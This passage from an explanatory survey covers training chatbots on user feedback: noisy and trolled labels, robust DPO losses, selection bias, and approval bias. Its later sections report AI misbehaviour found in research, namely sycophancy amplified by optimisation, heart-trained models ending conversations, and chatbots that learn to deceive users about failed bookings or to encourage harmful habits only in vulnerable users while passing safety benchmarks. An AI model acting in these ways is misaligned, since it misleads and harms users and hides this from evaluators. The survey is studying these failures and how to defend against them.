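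Many users were also hostile. Meta's safety classifier flagged offensive messages, and Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the share of flagged messages exceeded a threshold. They classed 26% of conversations as adversarial with a 5% threshold, 42% with a 2% threshold and 47% with a 1% threshold. A small trial before the press coverage had attracted far fewer adversarial conversations.

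In adversarial conversations (by the 5% threshold), crowdworkers approved of only 45.5% of the users' own messages, compared with 75.4% in standard conversations. This is a problem for methods like the self-feeding chatbot, which learns by imitating its users. The users' reactions to the chatbot's replies were less affected. In adversarial conversations, 80.9% of replies with a thumbs-up were good, compared with 76.6% of unmarked replies. In standard conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. People who insult a chatbot apparently often still rate it honestly, although their approval is less informative.

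### BlenderBot 3x

Meta used this data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Because reactions were sparse and noisy, the researchers first trained a reward model to classify messages as good or bad. They tested it on messages that all three crowdworkers had agreed on.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User reactions | 80.7% |
| User reactions, without unreliable users | 82.0% |
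| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered user reactions | 89.2% |

Each crowdworker label was much more useful than a user reaction. In a further comparison, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave an accuracy of 82.5%, higher than about 79,000 user reactions gave. Adding the reactions helped when crowdworker labels were scarce, but changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point once there were 7,700 or more. The test favours crowdworkers because their verdicts also supplied the correct answers, but a developer who can pay for a few thousand careful labels evidently gains a lot from them.

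The researchers then compared ways of using the conversations to train a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. They trained on bad replies with the CRINGE loss, which makes each bad token less likely than a plausible alternative. The "full" reward model in the table learned from crowdworkers' labels, user reactions and existing safety datasets. The last column shows word overlap with replies written by experts.

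| Deployment data added | Good, according to the full reward model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All user messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All chatbot replies | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies that users marked good or bad | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained on user reactions | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Replies the full reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Replies the full reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
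| The same, with a second round on new replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

User reactions improved the dialogue model more when they were used to train a reward model first than when they were used directly in training. The reward model can label every reply instead of one in 25, and it may smooth out individual mistakes. The percentages overstate the gains in the later rows, because the full reward model was used both to choose the data and to grade the results. The improvement is small on the overlap measure, which doesn't depend on the reward model.

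Meta ran three rounds for the full 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages, and used a label only if its probability exceeded 80%. They also added rules against repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had missed. Crowdworkers then judged replies in 213 conversations. They approved of 85.3% of the original model's replies, and of 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds.

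Users of the public site agreed, though less strongly. In 957 conversations, the share of replies with a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. However, users marked slightly more replies as nonsensical than before (0.52% against 0.38%), while crowdworkers marked fewer.

The share of replies that crowdworkers judged inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, but the contexts in that test were harmless. The researchers studied provocation separately, using the smaller model. Training on good and bad replies did not make that model safer in the most hostile conversations.

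| Training of the smaller model | Good, according to the full reward model | Safe in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Also unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| Also one stock reply for unsafe contexts | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Also varied stock replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Also varied stock replies, marked bad in safe contexts | 90.4% | 99.6% |

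When trained on unsafe replies as bad examples, the model learned what to avoid but not what to write, and it often became incoherent. Training it to give a single stock reply ("This seems to be a sensitive subject...") made it change the subject even in harmless conversations, much as correcting WildReward's refusal labels made WildReward favour refusing harmless requests. Naming the sensitive topic in the reply helped, as did adding counterexamples from safe conversations. The safety figures probably overstate the improvement, since the classifier used to measure safety had also selected the unsafe training examples, and a stock reply easily passes it.

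### Trolls in SafetyMix

The reward model improved slightly when Meta removed unreliable users. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and a benchmark for it called SafetyMix. Its task is to train a classifier for offensive messages when half of the users are trolls. Each user supplies about ten messages and labels them as safe or unsafe. Each training set has only 200 messages, so bad labels noticeably worsen the classifier.

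The methods look for labels that the rest of the data contradicts. The researchers split the messages into several parts, train a classifier on all parts but one, and have it predict the labels in the part they left out. They repeat this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label. They can then use the disagreements in several ways:

- Removal by example drops each message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
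- Removal by user drops everything from users whose labels disagree too often.
- The combined method drops the worst users and then the remaining suspicious messages.
- The soft method scores each message partly by the user's other messages.

The soft score is

score = α f(x) + (1 − α) × (average f of the same user's other messages)

where f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label. Suppose a user marks an ambiguous message as safe and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the message stays if the user's other labels average 0.9, because its score is 0.75. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.45 and the message goes. With α = 1, the user's record doesn't count.

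The table gives error rates on clean test data. Trolls who flip labels or choose them at random do so for 80% of their messages. The last column shows the error rate a developer could achieve by knowing exactly which examples to remove.

| What the trolls do | No defence | By example | By user | Combined | Soft | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
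| Flip labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Flip labels on deliberately tricky text | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only tricky unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

When trolls flip labels, the combined method cuts the error rate from 31% to 12%. It removes 83% of the trolls' examples, though only 54% of the examples it removes come from trolls. Losing some honest data does less harm than keeping the flipped labels. Removing whole users works less well on its own because even these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly.

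Every removal method raises the error rate in the last row, with the combined method raising it from 21% to 28%. The trolls in that row send insults without obvious swear words and always mark them safe. No honest user supplies similar text with the right label. The classifier therefore learns from some trolls that such text is safe, and its predictions agree with the other trolls' labels. Correct labels on honest users' unsafe messages may then look suspicious. Removal by example found only 12% of the bad labels, and 71% of the examples it removed were correctly labeled.

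Poor detection is only part of the explanation. Removal by user caught 63% of the bad labels and removed no good ones, yet it produced the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the labels also contributes, because correctly labeled unsafe messages are rare to begin with.

They also tried the soft score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The senders hadn't labeled these messages, so an existing safety classifier supplied the scores. Taking the sender's other messages into account again identified bad messages more accurately than judging each one alone. However, this requires a history, which someone who has pressed a button only once doesn't have.

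### Losses that assume a flip rate

Developers can also leave the bad labels in the data and correct the loss for them. Suppose that someone has reversed each preference label with probability ε, whatever the pair. Let L(u) = −log σ(u) be the DPO loss for a pair with the implicit gap u, so that L(−u) is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

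(1 − ε) L(u) + ε L(−u)

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) L(u) − ε L(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε = 0.2 and the policy favours reply A (the full warning about rice) over reply D (the dangerous advice) with a gap of 1, the DPO loss with clean labels is 0.31. Robust DPO gives a loss of −0.02 when the label is correct and 1.65 when someone has flipped it. The average, 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, is also 0.31. The effect of flips therefore cancels out over many pairs, although each flipped pair still pushes the policy towards the worse reply.

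The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the label, and the average push towards A. With clean labels, DPO's push towards A would be 0.27.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

If everyone prefers response A to response D but 20% of the labels are flipped, ordinary DPO settles where the policy's implied preference for A is 80%. Conservative DPO with a 20% smoothing rate softens these noisy labels again, so at 80% it is already pushing the policy back towards D. It settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. This protects against overconfidence but doesn't correct for the flipped labels.

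The correction in robust DPO makes its loss vary more from pair to pair. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, at a flip rate of ε it needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as much at 40%.

Their experiment trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) report less favourable results from a larger test in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They flipped labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and set the flip rate in both corrected losses to its true value. They then used a reward model to compare the outputs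 with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate would mean a full recovery.

| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

Robust DPO recovered most of the loss at 10% but only about a third of it at 30%. Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at every rate, which is consistent with the calculation above.

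### When the assumed rate is wrong

In practice, nobody knows the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put it at 20–40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% as typical. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on the HH-RLHF data and kept the best one, 10%.

Robust DPO leaves part of the damage in place if the estimated error rate is too low, and overshoots if it is too high. Suppose a developer assumes 20%, the true rate is 5% and everyone really prefers A. The average push towards A then never falls below 0.25, however large the gap between the two responses already is, so the loss alone puts no limit on how far the gap widens.

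Luo and colleagues ran simulations where preferences depend on a weighted sum of features and the method has to recover the weights. With no flipped preferences, the relative error was 0.16 for DPO and 0.45 for robust DPO, which assumes a flip rate. Real datasets contain errors even without added flips, but assuming a flip rate doesn't reliably help there either. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared conservative DPO with ordinary DPO using three models and seven benchmarks, and conservative DPO did better in only 3 of the 21 comparisons.

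In the simulations with random flips, robust DPO restored the strength of the preferences, which the flips had diluted, but did not change their direction. The overall error fell from 0.63 to 0.41, while the angle between the estimated and true weights stayed at 0.38 radians.

### Errors that depend on the reply

Randomly flipped labels mostly weaken a preference, but systematic errors can reverse it. If tired annotators misjudge long answers, or many users approve of a flattering one, the wrong labels reinforce each other. Assuming a single flip rate for the whole dataset can't correct this. When Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, robust DPO had the same error in direction as DPO, 0.59.

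Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the length of the replies, how predictable their text is and the size of the implicit gap. If p is the policy's probability for the recorded choice and εₓ is the pair's flip probability, their loss is

−log[(1 − εₓ) p + εₓ (1 − p)]

At εₓ = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 it trains the policy in the opposite direction. The researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets based on such features, trained a small Pythia model, and tested whether it ranked clean pairs correctly.

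| Loss, with 40% of labels flipped | UltraFeedback | HH Golden |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| Separate flip probabilities | 70.8% | 98.8% |

On UltraFeedback, the losses with a fixed rate performed at about chance level, but the replies suffered less than that result might imply. In comparisons with the starting model, ordinary DPO won 67.0% of the time with the original labels and 64.4% with 40% of them flipped, while the new method won 69.8% with the flipped labels. The test also favours the new method, because the flips were generated by a model of the same form as the method's own, and real annotators' mistakes may not follow that form.

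Other methods use only the policy's disagreement with a label. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO treats each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, based on how its implicit gap compares with other pairs'. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives every label full weight unless the policy clearly contradicts it, and can reverse it if the contradiction is strong enough. In the Qwen experiment, both won 53–55% of comparisons at every flip rate, so they did better than DPO on the original labels.

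Finding the flipped labels doesn't explain PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO, because it found them no more often than chance. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the same percentages of its corrections fell on flipped pairs. RW-DPO did better, at 26–51%, but had almost the same win rate. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were deliberately flipped. Part of their advantage may come from making training gentler, or from handling errors already in UltraFeedback.

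Single labels also limit what any such method can detect. Suppose that a developer knows the true gap d between two replies and that a flip is as likely as not. Luo and colleagues prove that even the best guess about whether someone flipped the label is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers the lower-reward response 5% of the time when the two rewards differ by 3, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. The remedy for close pairs is to collect labels from more people. Methods that discount labels the policy disagrees with, such as KTO, can also discount correct labels.

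### Limiting what one user can do

A few malicious raters can affect a model for everyone who uses it, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) calls for stronger defences against such feedback. Losses with a flip rate offer little protection because they assume that errors are random.

A simple precaution is to cap the number of reactions counted from each user. If 1,000 users give 5 reactions each and another gives 500, that user supplies 9% of the data. With a cap of 5 reactions, the share falls to 0.1%. Somebody with many accounts can get around a cap, so developers also need to check whether accounts behave alike.

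Trusted labels address the case in SafetyMix where every removal method failed. Paid annotators could label a sample of the tricky text, which would give the classifier reliable labels to offset the trolls' labels. Ju and colleagues suggest letting committed users settle doubtful cases, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism, though they didn't test this.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims to calculate a guaranteed limit on the harm that poisoned data can do when the attacker adapts during training. It tests this on reward learning with HelpSteer's human ratings, using a linear model on top of fixed text features. A limit calculated for the linear model doesn't carry over to reward models for current chatbots, which have billions of trainable parameters.

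## What user approval favours, and what happens when it is optimised

If labelling mistakes are random, a developer with enough labels can still see which reply people prefer. But more data doesn't correct approval bias, the systematic gap between what users react well to and what is correct, safe or good for them. If 60% of people prefer a reply that wrongly agrees with them, a million comparisons will still favour that reply.

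### Who presses the buttons

Part of the bias comes from who reacts. Suppose that 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 10% of the time. The developers receive 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, and would estimate from these that 44% of the replies were satisfactory. With 36 reactions, the margin of sampling error is about 16 percentage points. With a thousand times as many replies, the margin falls to half a point, but the estimate stays at 44% when the true figure is 80%.

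BlenderBot 3 shows a similar pattern. Crowdworkers approved of about 82% of its replies, but 48% of its users' reactions were thumbs-up. Going by the crowdworkers' approval rates, users gave a thumbs-up to 2.0% of the good replies and a thumbs-down to 5.8% of the bad ones.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing the number of reactions of each kind by the probability (the propensity) that such a user reacts:

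satisfied = 16 / 0.02 = 800

dissatisfied = 20 / 0.10 = 200

This gives the right answer, 80%. But if the developers assume that dissatisfied users react 5% of the time, they count 400 of them and arrive at 67%.

The logs don't reveal the true rates. They contain two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, while there are three unknowns: the share of satisfying replies and the two reaction rates. Each of these chatbots would produce the same log from 1,000 replies:

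| Replies that satisfy | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 16 | 20 |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested several corrections on about 10,000 replies from UltraFeedback. They counted a reply as satisfying if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% of replies met that standard. They then simulated users who reacted more on some topics than on others, and who were up to ten times as likely to react when dissatisfied. Only 26% of the reactions were positive. Weighting by each topic's overall reaction rate raised the estimate to 38%, still 25 points too low, because these weights correct for some topics attracting more reactions but not for dissatisfied users reacting more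 within a topic. When satisfaction did not affect who reacted, the same weights were off by only 0.2 points.

The most accurate estimate, 55%, came from a statistical model that started with rough assumptions about how often satisfied users react and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. Its 95% interval was wide, from 38% to 72%. The assumptions also suited the simulation, since they put satisfied users' reaction rate at about 7%, which was the simulated average. On a real service, the estimate would depend on how good the developers' guesses were.

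Developers can learn the rates more reliably by having people judge a random sample of replies, including those without reactions. With 400 judgements, the margin of error for the share of satisfying replies is about 4 percentage points. That may be all they need, and they can use the far more numerous reactions for narrower purposes, such as spotting a topic on which replies have suddenly become worse. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using an LLM to evaluate the transcripts, which are available even when the user gives no rating, while allowing for bias in its evaluations.

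Developers can apply the same weights to training examples. Suppose that users reward one in 200 good replies about their feelings but only one in 5,000 good replies about code. If the chatbot gives equal numbers of both, the rewarded set contains 25 replies about feelings for each one about code. Weights of 200 and 5,000 restore the balance, but a mistaken click on a coding answer counts 25 times as much as one on a reply about feelings. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that such weights also add variance in recommender systems and depend heavily on accurate propensities. Clipping the weights at 1,000 would limit the effect of a mistaken click but leave an imbalance of five to one. Weighting cannot restore a kind of reply that users never react to, because the rewarded set contains no examples of it.

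### Agreement and flattery

Even if every user reacted, their approval would favour some replies for the wrong reasons. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in several production assistants. They also examined existing human preference data and, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

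People also rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side in a personal conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In the other two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or did not.

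Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who talked to the sycophantic model were 13% more inclined to use it again, 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

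The experiments compared support with disapproval, with no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as support. The difference in quality ratings was also modest, at half a point to one point on a seven-point scale.

A modest preference can still have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect for the objective behind DPO, in which β sets the price of drift. If the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, training changes that probability by

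p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that agree, m₀ is the same average over the other replies, and Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

Suppose that the model agrees 30% of the time and that 60% of users prefer agreement to correction. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. With β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 39%. With β = 0.1, it raises the rate to 96%. The increase is smaller for models that rarely agree before training, because of the factor p(1 − p). If the original rate is 0.1%, training with β = 0.1 raises it to only about 5%.

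Shapira and colleagues also show that the average reward can be misleading, because strong optimisation favours the replies with the very highest scores. Suppose that half of a model's replies agree with a false belief. Nine tenths of these have a reward of 0, and the other tenth are so flattering that they have a reward of 3. The replies that correct the user all have a reward of 0.5. The corrections have the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.3, but the effect of best-of-n selection depends on n:

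| Samples per context | Selected replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

A developer who used the reward model to choose the best of four samples would conclude that it reduces sycophancy. With 64 samples, nearly every batch contains a flattering reply, and the reward model scores that reply highest.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because the fault lies in what people are asked to compare. This is true of more data of the same kind, but it doesn't rule out preference data altogether, because comparisons by people who have checked the facts would provide a different signal.

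### Hearts as a reward

Meta has trained a chatbot to win approval and tested it with real users. The training signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of replies with a heart on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for some differences in first-day use, but it doesn't show that the replies that received hearts made people come back.

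Han and colleagues trained a classifier based on Llama 3 8B to predict from the conversation whether a reply would receive a heart. They used a million replies and increased the share with hearts to 10%. They treated the rest as negative examples, including any that users liked but didn't react to. In a separate test on public comparison data, training on single labelled replies instead of pairs reduced accuracy by only about 3%.

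On later conversations, the classifier scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The two replies could come from different conversations, so part of this accuracy may come from recognising when people give hearts. The researchers found that the classifier distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies.

The classifier was nevertheless good at predicting how many hearts a new model would get. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, and averaged the classifier's scores for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. With ten versions, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99.

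The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B by repeatedly selecting the best of four replies, with a penalty on drift from the starting model. All three versions gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

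| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% rise is much less certain than the 28% rise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may send many.

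Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.25 means a judge would prefer a typical reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time.

Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful but hardly changed the length of its replies. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. When one user greeted it, a model trained on hearts replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a message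 was unclear.

If users heart 0.1% of replies, a 28% rise means 280 more hearts per million replies. The chatbot also said "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Selecting BlenderBot's replies for their chance of getting a user response had the opposite effect, so the choice of signal can lead a chatbot to prolong conversations or to end them.

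The heart classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, as the uncorrected version of WildReward did. Han and colleagues tried to remove the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. At either weight given to the heart reward, the rate of safety violations was still more than a percentage point higher than without it.

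### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

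OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined.

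OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode is consistent with harm from optimising approval, but OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from that signal.

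The OpenAI update provides better evidence about testing. A small number of users tried it before release, and OpenAI's measures of their reactions looked good. These trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between versions, and how much people use the model. If users approve of flattery, these measures will improve when a model becomes more flattering, whether or not the training caused the change. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update.

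OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics looked good, and that it would add sycophancy tests to the release process. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

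### Harm aimed at a few users

A chatbot trained on user approval can learn to treat people differently depending on what each one rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already safety-trained. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and the researchers used KTO to train the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

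The researchers created four situations in which users might reward a bad reply:

- A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

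The researchers then made the users in the first situation more realistic, so that most disliked encouragement of their habit and only a small group rewarded it. A short character description in the context made members of this group seem gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the other users seem independent. Even when the group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do so when the description didn't include their gullibility, as long as something in the context distinguished them.

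A dialogue model learns different replies for different contexts, so sound feedback from 98% of users did not cancel out the feedback from the other 2%. If the context distinguishes the small group, the model can earn a higher total reward by giving each group the replies it prefers than by treating everyone alike. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

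Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o mini screen conversations before training. They tested four filters:

1. The first asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful and dropped the conversation if so.
2. The second did the same but gave GPT-4o mini a list of principles to apply.
3. The third graded harm from 1 to 5 and dropped conversations that scored above 2.
4. The fourth used the first filter's question but kept the harmful conversations as negative examples for KTO.

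The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best, and using the finer grades together with negative examples didn't combine their benefits. In the booking situation, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

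For harmful habits and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies and kept many of the generated conversations out of training. The model still became more harmful by learning from borderline cases that had passed. A filter with a fixed threshold leaves the most highly rewarded permitted replies in the data, and these may be the closest to the threshold.

Mixing in public safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on safety benchmarks, which made them look less harmful than they were. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

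These experiments show what training can do when such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. The researchers wrote the situations and prompted the simulated users to reward harm. They acknowledge that the setup with undecided users is unrealistic, because simulated users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Real users may also reveal less about their weaknesses or give less consistent feedback, which would make them harder to recognise. But people who use a chatbot for months may reveal far more than a short description does, especially if it remembers earlier conversations. Because of the cost and the ethical problems, Williams and colleagues didn't run the experiment on real users.

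### What the remedies can do

Adding separate rewards for safety and helpfulness limits the damage, but with a weighted mix, developers can still give up some of both for more approval. At Meta, a weight of only 0.1 on hearts nearly tripled the share of replies with "bye". Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. This might stop the misplaced goodbyes, since the helpfulness model should give a low score to a goodbye that answers a greeting. It would reduce flattery less if the annotators whose judgements trained the helpfulness model liked flattery too.

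Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with the user. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level. In the earlier example, where 60% of users prefer agreement, a penalty of about 0.4 would keep the rate of such agreement at 30%. This removes the increase caused by training but not the sycophancy that was already there. Developers also need a way to detect when a user's belief is false, since a chatbot should agree with users who are right.

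Long-term signals can have the same bias as short-term feedback. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the model that flattered them, so a chatbot trained to bring users back might learn to flatter them. Han and colleagues add that retention is hard to predict from individual replies. Measuring whether the chatbot had helped would give a better signal. Developers could, for instance, ask users weeks later whether they had settled the conflict, but few would answer, and developers would again have to correct for who did.

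Filters work best on faults that a judge can see in a single conversation. In cases like the failed bookings, it may help to give the judge information that the user lacks, such as the record of tool errors, so that it can compare what the chatbot said with what happened. Developers would also need to update the filter between rounds of training, since the model may learn any faults that the last version missed.

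Before releasing a model, developers need to measure something other than user approval. Cheng and colleagues measure the share of replies that endorse a user's action. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 widely used models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. A developer could run this test on every new version and block a release if the rate rose.

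A test with a single kind of user could still miss harm aimed at a small group. If a chatbot behaves badly only with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Developers can look for this behaviour by asking the same question on behalf of many kinds of user and comparing the answers, although they have to guess which traits matter. Williams and colleagues recommend also inspecting suspicious replies to the conversations used in training, where the harmful behaviour is most likely to appear. Usually only the developer can do this, because outside testers don't have those conversations.

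## Does training on user feedback improve the model?

Chatbots often improve after training on conversations that contain user feedback. This alone doesn't show that the feedback helped, because ordinary chat training also improves a weak model, and the new training replies often come from a stronger model. Researchers disagree about how much improvement remains after accounting for these effects.

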